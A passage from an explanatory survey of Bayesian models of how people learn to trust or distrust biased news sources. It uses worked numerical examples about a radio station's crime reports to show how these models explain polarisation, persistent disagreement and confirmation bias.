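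From her point of view, the average of $n$ reports, $\bar{s}_n$, has a variance of $\sigma_0^2+\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n$. Only the first term comes from the truth, so she attributes that share of any surprise to the truth:

$$m_n=m_0+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n}\,(\bar{s}_n-m_0)$$

As the reports accumulate, the random errors average out and the last term in the denominator disappears. The bias doesn't average out, because it is the same in every report. However long she listens, the source can move her estimate by no more than a fraction

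$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_\beta^2}$$

of the distance between her prior estimate and its average report.

| Uncertainty about the bias relative to uncertainty about the truth ($\sigma_\beta/\sigma_0$) | Greatest share of the distance she can move |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 20% |

Suppose she starts with an estimate of no change and a standard deviation of 2 points for both the truth and the bias. A station whose reports average a 3 per cent rise can move her estimate to at most 1.5 per cent. If the random errors also have a standard deviation of 2 points, she moves a third of the way to the station's figure after one bulletin and 48 per cent of the way after ten, so the rest of the year's bulletins make almost no difference. Her final standard deviation is 1.4 points, whereas the baseline agents had one of 0.09 around a worse estimate.

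This doubt matters even more if she also has unbiased experience. In the baseline, the station's 3-point bias left a lasting error of 2.4 points, because the weight of its reports grew as fast as the weight of her experience. With the doubt, the station's reports combined can never carry more weight than a single observation with variance $\sigma_\beta^2$, while her experience keeps accumulating. With the figures above and the daily experience from the baseline, the error after a year is about 0.03 points. The error shrinks much more slowly if the agent is nearly sure that the station is unbiased. If $\sigma_\beta$ is only 0.1 points, the error after a year is still about 2 points.

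The limit applies only to the share of the distance that she moves. If the station reported a rise of 30 per cent instead of 3, she would move ten times as far. With normal distributions, even an outlandish report has its full proportional effect, so in a model of a propagandist that uses this form, greater exaggeration always shifts opinion further.

### How the same reports can drive people apart

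Unknown bias also explains why disagreement can last. Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, studies a public source whose reports everyone hears. Since the reports reveal only the sum of the truth and the bias, people divide it according to their initial beliefs. Let $k$ be the share of a surprise that they eventually attribute to the truth. If they all have the same $k$, and their initial estimates of the truth are unrelated to their expectations about the bias, the variance of their final opinions is

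$$(1-k)^2V_\theta+k^2V_b$$

where $V_\theta$ is the variance across people of their initial estimates of the truth and $V_b$ is the variance of the biases they expect. If everyone expects the same bias and $k$ is 0.5, the variance of their opinions falls to a quarter of its initial value but never reaches zero. If they agree about the truth and disagree about the source, $V_\theta$ is zero and the second term creates a disagreement about the truth that wasn't there before.

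For two people with the same $k$ (between 0 and 1) to move away from each other, the one with the higher opinion must have expected lower reports. Suppose Ana thinks crime has risen by 2 per cent and expects the station to understate the figure by 4 points. Ben thinks crime has risen by 1 per cent and expects the station to overstate it by 3 points. Ana expects to hear a fall of 2 per cent, and Ben expects to hear a rise of 4 per cent. The reports average a rise of 3 per cent. With $k$ at 0.5, Ana moves up to 4.5 per cent and Ben moves down to 0.5 per cent, so the gap between them grows from 1 point to 4.

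This can happen even when the source is unbiased. In one of Suen's simulations, the reports are unbiased, the true value is 0.2, and all learners start with an estimate of 0.3. Their estimates end up as far apart as 0.33 and 0.18 only because they expected different biases.

However, uncertainty about the bias does not by itself make people's opinions diverge. If Ana and Ben had expected the same bias, the station would have brought their estimates closer together. To isolate the effect of the public source, Suen also leaves out private information and conversation. If Ana and Ben also had unbiased experience of crime, it would gradually move both their estimates back towards the truth.

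### Doubting the source's account of itself

Noor and Yang start with rules that a sensible person's choices might obey and work out what suspicion such a person must have, whereas the models above start with a particular suspicion and derive its effects. They keep all the rules that characterise Bayesian updating except homogeneity, the rule that only the ratio of a report's likelihoods matters.

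They prove that the person must then behave like a Bayesian who mixes two accounts of how the reports arise. One is the account she has been given, and the other is an alternative of her own. If $w$ is her trust in the stated account, her likelihood for a report $s$ in any state of the world $\omega$ is

$$w\,P_{\text{stated}}(s\mid\omega)+(1-w)\,P_{\text{alt}}(s\mid\omega)$$

Under a mild extra condition, an agent's choices determine a single value of $w$ and, if $w$ is below 1, a single alternative, so an analyst could test the theory. This requires $w$ and the alternative to stay the same whatever account the source gives of itself.

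For a single report, Bovens and Hartmann's model is the special case in which the stated account is a source that is always right, the alternative is the coin, and $w$ is $\rho$.

The mixture also explains why a rare message lowers trust. Suppose an agent whose prior that crime is rising is 20 per cent hears that the station reports a rise on 80 per cent of mornings if crime is rising and 20 per cent if it is not. She gives this account a weight of 0.5 and gives the other 0.5 to the possibility that the editor reports a rise every morning. For her, the probability of a report of a rise is then 0.9 if crime is rising and 0.6 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, compared with 4 under the stated account. After such a report, her belief rises to 27 per cent, but it would rise to 50 per cent if she trusted the station completely.

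Now suppose the message is a special crime alert. The station says that it issues one on 8 per cent of days if crime is rising and 2 per cent if it is not. The stated ratio is still 4, but she suspects that a dishonest editor would issue an alert every day. Her likelihoods are therefore 0.54 and 0.51, and her belief that crime is rising moves only from 20 to 21 per cent. An alert is much more likely from a dishonest station than from an honest one, so her trust in the stated account falls from 50 per cent to 3 per cent. After the ordinary report, it would have fallen only to 24 per cent.

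The rare message lowers trust here because it is common under her alternative account. In general, trust falls when the message was less likely under the stated account than under the alternative, and rises when it was more likely. A rare message need not weaken the conclusion. In Noor and Yang's example, a sibling who normally telephones sends a text asking for money. The text might be a scam, but it might also suggest an emergency, which would make the request more convincing.

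If the alternative gives no information about the truth, as with the editor who always reports a rise, the agent never reacts more strongly than a fully trusting Bayesian would. The same evidence also changes her opinion less when it comes in a rarer message. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed (2026) that found this pattern on average.

Their theorem is about a single report. When they consider two, they treat each as a separate draw from the mixture, as if the agent had to judge the source's honesty afresh each time. If the source's honesty doesn't change, a modeller should apply the mixture to the whole series of reports. Otherwise, the model will again count the same doubt repeatedly.

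Noor and Yang also show when mixed evidence can strengthen opposing views. Suppose two people with opposite opinions each hear one report for H and one against it, treat the reports as separate draws, and give the stated account the same weight. If they consider the same alternative, the two reports must shift their log-odds in the same direction. Both can become more convinced of their original positions only if they suspect different things about the source, so a modeller who wants this result has to give the agents different suspicions.

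### When a report pushes belief the other way

A report of H lowers an agent's belief in H if she thinks the report is more probable when H is false than when it is true. With Noor and Yang's mixture, this happens when

$$w\,P_{\text{stated}}(s\mid H)+(1-w)\,P_{\text{alt}}(s\mid H)<w\,P_{\text{stated}}(s\mid\neg H)+(1-w)\,P_{\text{alt}}(s\mid\neg H)$$

Distrust alone doesn't satisfy this condition. An agent who thinks the station would report a rise whatever the facts ignores the report. To move away from it, she must think the station is more likely to report a rise when there is no rise than when there is one.

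Suppose the station's owner also sells burglar alarms, and the agent suspects that he promotes crime stories hardest when sales are slow, which is when crime is not rising. If she is right, the station reports a rise on 30 per cent of mornings when crime is rising and on 90 per cent when it is not. The stated figures are still 80 and 20 per cent. If her trust in the stated account is above 0.5, a report of a rise increases her belief that crime is rising. At exactly 0.5 the report has no effect, and below 0.5 it reduces her belief. With trust of 0.4 and a prior of 0.3, one report lowers her belief to 0.26.

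Other models reach the same condition in different ways. Bovens and Hartmann's agent can't treat a claim about H itself as evidence against that claim, because the worst source she can imagine answers at random. The philosopher Erik Olsson's model, which Merdes and colleagues compare with theirs, also allows for sources that systematically say the opposite of the truth. In his model, the agent's response depends on her average estimate of how often the source is right. If that average is 0.4 and her prior is 0.3, an assertion of H lowers her belief to 0.22. Merdes and colleagues think it is a problem that an agent's initial opinions can determine whether the same report counts for or against a claim.

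In Suen's model, the reversal happens because people expect the bias to depend on the truth. Suppose someone hears a surprisingly good report about a vaccine, but believes that the news channel exaggerates most when a vaccine is performing badly. They take the good report as a sign of a large bias, and therefore of a poor vaccine. Suen calls such people defiant learners. The correlation they expect between truth and bias must be below $-\sigma_0/\sigma_\beta$, which is possible only if they are more uncertain about the bias than about the truth.

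This can increase disagreement across a whole population. Suen simulates 200 people who begin with widely different opinions of the truth and the source. The variance of their opinions about the truth falls from 0.505 to 0.365 when they expect no correlation between truth and bias, but rises to 0.675 when they expect a correlation of −0.65, which is strong enough in this case to make them all defiant.

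An agent who allows for a source's bias can lower her estimate after a report without being defiant. Suppose a listener thinks crime has risen by 2 per cent and expects the station to add 3 points. She expects to hear 5 per cent, so a report of 3 per cent lowers her estimate even though it is above what she believed. To tell whether she is defiant, a modeller can increase the reported figure and see which way her estimate moves. It will go up if she is only allowing for bias, and down if she is defiant.

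## Letting agents learn whether to trust the source

An agent who is unsure about the station will change how much she trusts it over the year. Each bulletin is evidence about both the station and crime, so she uses Bayes' rule to revise both beliefs at once. How her trust changes depends on what she can compare the bulletins with, which may be her existing opinion, a fact-checker's verdict or her own reasoning.

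### Updating on the claim and the source together

Suppose an agent thinks the station is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and that an unreliable station would choose each morning's report by tossing a coin. Her prior for H, the claim that crime is rising, is 0.3. There are four possibilities, since H may be true or false and the station may be reliable or unreliable, and one report of a rise changes their probabilities.

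| Possibility | Before | Chance of a "rise" report | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable station, crime rising | 0.15 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Reliable station, crime not rising | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreliable station, crime rising | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| Unreliable station, crime not rising | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

Adding up the rows shows that her belief in H has risen to 0.56, but her trust in the station has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375. A neighbour who also starts with a trust of 0.5, but has a prior of 0.7 for H, hears the same bulletin. His belief rises to 0.875 and his trust to 0.583.

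In general, if $\rho$ is an agent's trust, $h$ her prior for H and $a$ the probability that an unreliable source asserts H, her trust after one assertion is

$$P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{assertion of H})=\frac{\rho h}{\rho h+(1-\rho)a}$$

As far as she can tell, a reliable source has probability $h$ of asserting H and an unreliable one has probability $a$. If the source asserts H, her trust rises when $h$ is greater than $a$ and falls when it is smaller. She can't know in advance which way her trust will move. The agent with a prior of 0.3 expects a bulletin reporting a rise with probability 0.4, which would lower her trust to 0.375, and one that doesn't with probability 0.6, which would raise it to 0.583. Weighted by these probabilities, the average is 0.5, which equals her initial trust.

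The report also links her two beliefs. If the station is reliable, crime is certainly rising, and if it is unreliable, the chance is still 0.3. To interpret the next bulletin correctly, a simulation has to store all four probabilities, not just her overall trust and her overall belief in H.

### Why agreement looks like quality

An outlet that wants readers to trust it can exploit this inference. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models a newspaper that cares only about profit and readers who care only about the truth. A high-quality newspaper always learns the truth and prints it, while an ordinary one receives a tip that is right with probability $\pi$ and can print whatever it chooses.

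Suppose readers think there is a 70 per cent chance that crime is rising, and $\pi$ is 0.8. They expect a high-quality paper to report a rise with probability 0.7. An ordinary paper that printed its tips honestly would do so with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.62. A report of a rise is therefore slight evidence of quality, which gives an ordinary paper a reason to print one even when its tip indicates that crime is not rising.

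If readers never find out the truth, the paper misreports some of its contrary tips, until it reports a rise exactly as often as a high-quality paper would. The share it misreports is

$$\frac{(2h-1)(1-\pi)}{h(1-\pi)+(1-h)\pi}$$

which is 21 per cent here. If it misreported more, contradicting the readers would become the sign of quality. The share doesn't depend on how many high-quality papers readers think there are, so even a tiny chance of meeting one is enough to create the slant.

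The slant shrinks as readers become more likely to learn the truth afterwards, and it disappears once that likelihood is high enough. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that local sports columnists, whose forecasts readers can check within days, do not excessively favour the home team. Competition can reduce slant in the same way, because a rival may expose a false report, but adding more outlets with the same owner may not reduce it.

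A source with fixed views gains from the same inference as a newspaper that adjusts to its readers, even though it adjusts nothing. Repeating its claim makes it more credible to people who already agreed and less credible to those who didn't. But if agents think an unreliable station would report a rise every morning, $a$ is 1, and since $h$ is always below 1, no report of a rise can increase their trust.

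### Checking the source's past reports

If an agent judges a source by her existing opinion, her trust is only as reliable as that opinion. Fact-checks give her independent evidence to compare with the source's reports. They are easiest to model when the source reports on a series of separate questions and the agent later learns the answers.

Suppose the station answers a new yes/no question every day, half of the true answers are H, and the station always says H. The agent thinks the station either is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true, or always says H.

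If a fact-check shows that the answer was not H, the station's report was five times as likely from a source that always says H (probability 1) as from one that is right 80 per cent of the time (probability 0.2). This adds ln 5, or 1.61, to the log-odds that it always says H. If the fact-check confirms H, it adds ln 1.25, or 0.22. Even a correct report lowers her trust a little, because a source that is right 80 per cent of the time would sometimes have missed it. The average per check is

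$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{0.2}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{0.8}\approx0.92$$

Her log-odds must change by ln 81, or 4.39, for her odds to go from 9 to 1 in favour of the accurate source to 9 to 1 against it. This takes about five checks, few enough for luck to matter. There is a 1 in 32 chance that all five answers are H, in which case her trust falls only from 90 to 75 per cent.

How quickly she changes her mind depends on whether she has thought of the right alternative. Suppose she instead compares "right 80 per cent of the time" with "right half the time", and records only whether each report was correct. The station is right on half the checked questions, but each check now gives only 0.22 units of evidence on average, so the same change of mind takes about twenty checks.

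Counting correct reports can even mislead an agent. If H were the right answer nine times in ten, a station that always said H would be right 90 per cent of the time. An agent who kept a simple tally would trust it more than a source that was right 80 per cent of the time, even though she could learn nothing from the station's reports. An agent should therefore record separately how often the source asserts H when H is true and how often it does so when H is false. For this station both rates are 100 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

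A modeller also has to specify which reports the fact-checkers examine. If they publish only refutations, even an honest source's record will contain only mistakes, and an agent who treats that record as a random sample will trust the source too little. An agent can also trust a source too much, for example when a station reports accurately on football scores and the weather, which anyone can check, and slants only its crime bulletins, on a question that nobody can settle. Checks will then raise the station's credibility, and an agent who assumes that it is equally accurate on every subject will also trust the crime bulletins.

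### When nobody reveals the truth

Without fact-checks, an agent can still learn from how one-sided the reports are, provided she knows how often the true answer is H. If half the answers are H, a source that is right 80 per cent of the time will say H on half the days. A source that always says H is twice as likely to say it on any given day, so each unchecked report of H adds 0.69 to the log-odds that the source is of this kind. Seven unchecked reports provide roughly as much evidence as five checked ones.

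A more careful source could avoid this by saying H on a random half of the days. Its unchecked reports would look exactly like those of the accurate source, so the agent would have to check about twenty of them to expose it.

On a single lasting question, she has no such background frequency. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) studies what a strategic source would do in that case. An honest source receives private signals that are right 75 per cent of the time and passes them on. A source that wants people to believe H, whether or not it is true, can send random messages, 75 per cent of which assert H. An honest source would assert H equally often if H were true, so the audience can't tell the two apart however many messages it receives.

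Three possibilities remain: H is true and the source is honest, H is true and the source is dishonest, or H is false and the source is dishonest. An agent who starts with a belief in H of 0.3 and trust in the source of 0.5 ends with a belief of 0.46 and trust of 0.23. She would end with the same belief if she expected a dishonest station to report a rise every morning, but the random messages let the source include some contrary reports without revealing that it is dishonest.

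Cheng and Hsiaw also let people pay to discover the truth after hearing the messages. This does not remove the misleading strategy, because only some people choose to pay, and some of those who pay don't need to. Concern for its reputation may deter a source from misleading people, but it may then say nothing informative. The free fact-checks in the example above worked because they covered a long series of past questions and everyone saw them.

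Agents can't learn which sources to trust by comparing many doubtful ones with one another, unless they already trust something to check them against. Gentzkow and colleagues prove that an agent who trusts nothing in advance can never rule out that a given source is perfectly accurate, that it is worthless, or that it reports the exact reverse of the truth. If she began by treating accuracy and its reverse as equally likely, the reports will never change her estimate of the facts.

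### Agents who judge sources by their own reasoning

In the main model of Gentzkow and colleagues, the agent judges how far to trust a source by comparing it with the private check mentioned earlier, her own reasoning and experience, which she assumes are free of political bias whether or not they are.

Each period brings a new question with true answer $\theta_t$, and nobody ever reveals the answer. Each question also has a party line $v_t$, the answer that one political side would like. In reality the party line is unrelated to the truth. With every quantity scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the source's report $s_t$ and the agent's own conclusion $x_t$ are

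$$s_t=\alpha\theta_t+\beta v_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad x_t=a\theta_t+bv_t+\eta_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the source's accuracy, the correlation between its reports and the truth, and $\beta$ is its bias, its reports' correlation with the party line. The accuracy and bias of the agent's reasoning are now $a$ and $b$. The errors $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ are independent of each other and of everything else.

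In the simplest case, the agent knows $a$ and doesn't know the party line. Over many questions she learns how closely the source agrees with her. The correlation between $x_t$ and $s_t$ has one part that comes from the truth and one that comes from the party line:

$$\text{corr}(x,s)=a\alpha+b\beta$$

She believes that $b$ is zero, so she attributes all of the agreement to the truth. She therefore divides the correlation by $a$ to find the source's accuracy, and arrives at

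$$\text{perceived accuracy}=\alpha+\beta\,\frac{b}{a}$$

The error depends on the ratio of the agent's bias to her accuracy, so a small bias can have a large effect if her judgement is poor. Someone who knows that she understands little about crime statistics expects her opinions to correlate only weakly even with those of a perfect source, so she treats slight agreement as strong evidence that a source is accurate.

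Suppose $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.1, so her reasoning leans slightly towards the station owner's party. She can hear three sources.

| Source | True accuracy $\alpha$ | Bias $\beta$ | Correlation with her reasoning | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral newspaper | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| The owner's station | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| The rival party's station | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.04 | −0.2 |

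She trusts the owner's station most, although the newspaper is far more accurate. The two party stations are equally accurate, but she thinks the rival's reports point away from the truth. A listener with the opposite bias would reverse her ranking of the two stations, and an unbiased one would assess all three sources correctly.

These numbers meet Gentzkow and colleagues' conditions for the formula, which are that $b$ is at most $a$ and that the absolute values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ sum to at most 1 for every source. Outside those limits, the formula could give a perceived accuracy above 1, and the agent would realise that something was wrong with her model. The table also fits their result that trust rises with a source's bias towards the agent's own side. A pure fixed-view source, which only reports the party line, has an $\alpha$ of 0 and a $\beta$ of 1. Its perceived accuracy is $b/a$,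 or 0.5, so she trusts it as much as the newspaper. As $a$ falls towards $b$, her trust in it approaches 1.

An agent who can follow only one source tries them all for a while and then keeps the one she trusts most. On each question, her estimate is the source's report multiplied by its perceived accuracy. If she ignored the news and guessed zero every time, her mean squared error would be 1. The newspaper would reduce it to 0.75. She expects the owner's station to reduce it to 0.64, but the station actually raises the error to 1.12.

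A listener with the opposite bias chooses the rival station. If the two stations' random errors are unrelated, the correlation between the two listeners' estimates is −0.6. They disagree on most questions, even though their own reasoning differs only slightly and an accurate newspaper is available to both.

The formula describes the long run, which may take a very long time to reach. After 365 questions, the measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, or 0.26 in perceived accuracy after dividing by 0.2. A year is therefore enough for her to tell the two party stations apart, but not to rank the owner's station reliably above the newspaper.

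If she also knows the party line on each question, she notices that it has a 0.1 correlation with her own conclusions. Since she thinks she is unbiased, she concludes that the party tends to be right, and estimates the correlation between its line and the truth at $b/a$, or 0.5. The neutral newspaper doesn't lean towards the party line, so she sees it as biased towards the other side, with a $\beta$ of −0.29. She still recognises the owner's station as biased, but puts its $\beta$ at 0.58 instead of 0.8.

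If the agent is also unsure how accurate her own reasoning is, she can become overconfident. Suppose she meets a perfectly accurate, neutral source. Her conclusions have a correlation of 0.2 with its reports and 0.1 with the party line, and the reports and the party line are uncorrelated. Unbiased reasoning with an accuracy of 0.2 couldn't match both so well, so she concludes that her accuracy is at least 0.224. In this model, biased agents never underestimate their own accuracy.

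The argument depends heavily on the assumption that she is certain she is unbiased. Gentzkow and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people underestimate their biases, and show that the main results still hold if she admits to a small enough bias. Better reasoning weakens the effect. If her accuracy doubled to 0.4 with the same bias, the perceived accuracy of the owner's station would fall to 0.4 and she would prefer the newspaper. In the limiting case, she judges sources against a perfect fact-check, with $a=1$ and $b=0$, and learns the true accuracy of each.

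*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Horner and Onuchic, 2026) finds that judges with more precise private information are more likely to identify the real expert and learn the truth. A mixture of good and bad sources may therefore help well-informed people more than badly informed ones, widening the gap between them.

### One source or many

In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, hearing all sides can reduce disagreement, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

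In one example, two listeners have an accuracy of 0.2 and biases of 0.1 in opposite directions, and are slightly unsure of their own accuracy. They can choose among a neutral source and two party sources with biases of $\beta$ and $-\beta$. None of the sources makes random errors, so the neutral one is perfectly accurate. Gentzkow and colleagues measure disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1, as a quarter of the average squared gap between the two listeners' estimates.

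| Bias of the party sources | Disagreement if each hears only the source they trust most | Disagreement if both hear all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 |

When the party sources have a bias of 0.6, each listener prefers the one on their own side, and hearing all three reduces disagreement. When the bias is 0.9, the party sources are so inaccurate that both listeners choose the neutral one. If they then hear all three instead, they begin to disagree.

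This happens because a listener who knows how to separate the truth from the party line can recover both from several sources without random errors. Each listener thinks the best combination is the one that most resembles their own reasoning. Listeners therefore mix the reports in proportion to their own accuracy and bias, and so recreate the slanted source they would have trusted most, even though the set of sources is balanced.

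Competition between outlets can also increase disagreement here, contrary to Gentzkow and Shapiro's result. A single profit-seeking outlet stays neutral when it has equal numbers of listeners on each side, but free entry brings in an outlet tailored to each side. In their model, a competitor's report could expose a false one. Here nobody reveals the truth, so a rival can only offer listeners views closer to their own.

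### When endless evidence settles neither question

In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show that eventual agreement among Bayesian agents who hear the same reports forever depends on the agents being certain what the reports mean. With that certainty, they might be expected to agree even without an independent standard to check the reports against.

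Return to the single lasting question of whether crime is rising. Over time, everybody learns the share of bulletins that report a rise. Call it $\phi$. Before listening, agent $i$ had a prior $h_i$ for H, and also some idea of which shares were likely if H were true and which if it were false. If $f_i$ is the probability density that she gave to each share, her belief after endless reports is

$$P_i(H\mid\text{all reports})=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-h_i}{h_i}\cdot\dfrac{f_i(\phi\mid\neg H)}{f_i(\phi\mid H)}}$$

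More bulletins can't change this, because the agents have already learned $\phi$ exactly from earlier ones. Two agents with different densities can draw different conclusions from the same share for ever.

In an example adapted from theirs, Carla's prior probability that crime is rising is one third and Dan's is two thirds. Carla thinks the station will report a rise on about 80 per cent of mornings if crime is rising and 20 per cent if it is not, give or take 1 percentage point. Dan expects about 70 and 30 per cent. Each also allows a 1 per cent chance that the bulletins carry no information about crime, in which case the share of mornings with a reported rise is equally likely to take any value.

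If the station reports a rise on 80 per cent of mornings, Carla becomes more than 99.9 per cent sure that crime is rising. Dan never expected an informative station to produce that share, so he decides that the bulletins are meaningless and stays at two thirds. If the share is 70 per cent, Dan becomes almost certain and Carla stays at one third. If it is 90 per cent, both dismiss the bulletins and keep their original opinions. Without that 1 per cent of doubt, a share of 90 per cent would have made both of them certain of H.

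Before the first bulletin, Carla is nearly sure that she will learn the truth and that Dan will not, while Dan expects the opposite. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a similar disagreement can arise from very little doubt about what the reports mean. Any model in which agents are certain of the meaning can be modified, by adding a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty, so that they still disagree substantially in the long run.

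Whether the doubt has this effect depends on how quickly an agent's probabilities fall as the share moves away from the one she expects. A small doubt can cause lasting disagreement if the distribution has heavy tails, like a Pareto, but not if it has thin tails, like a normal, and the conditions of the paper's theorem hold. A modeller who picks a distribution for convenience may therefore be deciding whether the agents can end up disagreeing.

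Agreement can also be temporary. When the uncertainty is small, two agents' beliefs may stay very close for a long time before moving apart, because the agents disagree about the exact value of the share and early reports give only a rough idea of it. Agents need several years of bulletins, rather than a month's worth, to tell 70 per cent from 80 per cent well. A simulation that stops as soon as opinions agree would miss the later separation.

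Agents of this kind can also reverse their conclusions as evidence accumulates. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country suspect a secret weapons programme, but if they go on to find it everywhere, they suspect a faulty instrument instead.

### Shortcuts that use a report twice

All these agents update their beliefs about the source and the facts together. People may find that difficult, and some models replace it with simpler steps. Gentzkow and colleagues contrast their agents with those in a 2022 theory by Cheng and Hsiaw. The agents in that theory combine the two kinds of information incorrectly, first using a report to revise their trust in the source and then using the revised trust, instead of the original, to interpret the same report.

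The two neighbours from the start of the section have priors of 0.3 and 0.7. Under exact updating, one report of a rise moves them to 0.56 and 0.875, so the gap between them narrows from 0.40 to 0.31. If they instead use the report twice, first to update their trust in the source and then to update their opinion, the sceptical neighbour lowers her trust to 0.375 and moves only to 0.49. The other raises his trust to 0.583 and moves to 0.90, so the gap widens slightly, to 0.41.

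The order in which they hear sources also begins to matter. Suppose an agent with a prior of 0.5 hears one station report a rise and then another report no rise, and initially gives each an even chance of being reliable. An exact Bayesian returns to 0.5. An agent who uses each report twice reaches 0.75 after the first station, so she distrusts the second before she uses its report to update her opinion, and ends at 0.6. In the opposite order, she would end at 0.4.

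Laputa, a simulation program based on Olsson's model, separates the two beliefs in a different way. Each agent has a belief $h$ in the claim and a spread of probabilities over the source's possible accuracies $r$, with an average of $\bar r$. When the source asserts H, her belief becomes

$$\frac{h\bar r}{h\bar r+(1-h)(1-\bar r)}$$

and she multiplies the probability of each possible accuracy by $rh+(1-r)(1-h)$, rescaling so that they add up to 1. For one report, both results match exact joint updating. But the program then treats her new belief and her new trust as independent, and so loses the link between them.

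Suppose two agents think the station's accuracy is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, and the station asserts H ten times in a row.

| Prior for H | Belief after 10 reports, exact joint updating | Belief after 10 reports, Laputa's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |

The exact agents come to agree, since ten identical reports are most likely if the station is accurate and H is true. Under Laputa's rules, the sceptical agent's belief in H rises to 0.41 after two reports, but her trust in the station falls with each one because she still thinks H is probably false. After the second report she thinks the station is wrong more often than right, so every further assertion of H lowers her belief in it. The lasting division between the two agents comes entirely from the shortcut.

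Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow distinguish two ways of learning about a source: comparing its reports with what one already expects, as Laputa's agents do, and comparing them with outcomes. They warn that using expectations can entrench a mistake, since an agent who starts out wrong will lose trust in the sources that could correct her. Exact joint updating still carries this risk, as the falling trust of the agent with a prior of 0.3 showed, but it avoids the extra division in the table. With two possible answers and two possible accuracies, a program using it needs to store only four probabilities for each agent.

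## Modelling what agents filter out

Every agent so far has heard all the station's reports and updated on them as her assumptions required, even when she had learned to distrust the station. Real listeners also filter the reports. They may discount a claim because it is far from what they already think, interpret it in light of their own or their group's beliefs, or never hear it because they have switched to another station.

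Researchers often call all of these filters confirmation bias, but their effects differ when a source repeats itself. Some only slow the source's influence on an agent's opinions, while others stop it completely. With one filter, all the reports an agent ever receives from the source have exactly the same combined effect as a single report.

### Discounting a distant claim

Suppose the townspeople are estimating the share of households that burglars will target this year, a number between 0 and 1. An agent's estimate is $x$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the station always states $S$. In Martins's 2009 model, the agent thinks a speaker is informed with probability $p$. An informed speaker states the truth plus a normally distributed error. The agent assumes this error has the same standard deviation as her own estimate, because speakers don't say how sure they are. An uninformed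 speaker is equally likely to state any number between 0 and 1.

If she knew that the station was informed, she would give its figure the same weight as her own and move halfway towards it. If she knew that it was uninformed, she wouldn't move. Her new estimate is therefore

$$x'=x+p^*\,\frac{S-x}{2},\qquad p^*=\frac{p\,g(d)}{p\,g(d)+(1-p)}$$

where $d$ is the distance between $S$ and $x$, and $p^*$ is the probability that the station is informed, given what it said. The function $g(d)$ is the probability density she assigns to an informed speaker stating a figure at that distance. An uninformed speaker's figure has a density of 1 everywhere, so $1-p$ needs no multiplier.

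An informed figure can differ from her estimate because the speaker is wrong or because she is. The variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances, $2\sigma^2$, so the exact density is

$$g(d)=\frac{1}{2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}$$

The published formula, which Martins repeats in his framework paper, uses a variance of $\sigma^2$ instead:

$$g(d)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

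The table shows how far one report moves an agent with $p=0.7$ and $\sigma=0.1$. The weight $p^*$ is in brackets.

| Distance from the source | Step if she never doubted the source | Step with the published weight | Step with the exact weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.042 (0.85) | 0.042 (0.84) |
| 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.014 (0.09) | 0.061 (0.41) |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.000009 (0.00003) | 0.003 (0.01) |

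The exact and published formulas hardly differ for nearby claims, but the exact one filters distant claims much less. At a distance of 0.3 it moves the agent more than four times as far, and at 0.5 more than 300 times as far. If her uncertainty stays at 0.1, she needs 19 reports to halve a distance of 0.5 with the exact weight, and about 2,500 with the published one. A modeller who copies the published formula will therefore make agents much more closed-minded than the stated assumptions imply.

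With either formula, a source that exaggerates too much moves the agent less, because she concludes that it is probably guessing. With the exact weight, her opinion moves most, by about 0.07, when the source is 0.23 away from her. By contrast, when an agent was unsure only about the size of a source's bias, a figure ten times as extreme moved her ten times as far.

The agent forms this doubt anew with each report, which suits chance meetings between strangers better than repeated reports from one source. In his framework paper, Martins let agents remember how much they trusted each speaker. Their trust ended up at 1 for people who shared their final opinion and at 0 for everyone else, but the final opinions were much the same as without this memory. He had also found only minor differences between $p=0.7$ and $p=0.99$. An agent's uncertainty about her own estimate has far more influence than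 $p$ on what she filters out.

### How growing certainty shuts a source out

An agent who updates her uncertainty as well as her estimate becomes harder to move as she grows more certain. Martins gives the rule

$$\sigma'^2=\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{p^*}{2}\right)+p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^2$$

The first term reduces her variance, by up to half if she is sure that the speaker is informed. The second increases it when she can't tell whether to move halfway or stay where she is.

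Suppose the station's figure is 0.3 away from an agent's, and before she turns on the radio she talks to five neighbours who share her estimate exactly. Each conversation cuts her variance almost in half, and her standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.02. The station's figure is now many more standard deviations from hers, so its weight drops from 0.09 to less than $10^{-45}$ with the published formula, and to below $10^{-19}$ even with the exact one. Her estimate will not move noticeably towards the station's however long she listens.

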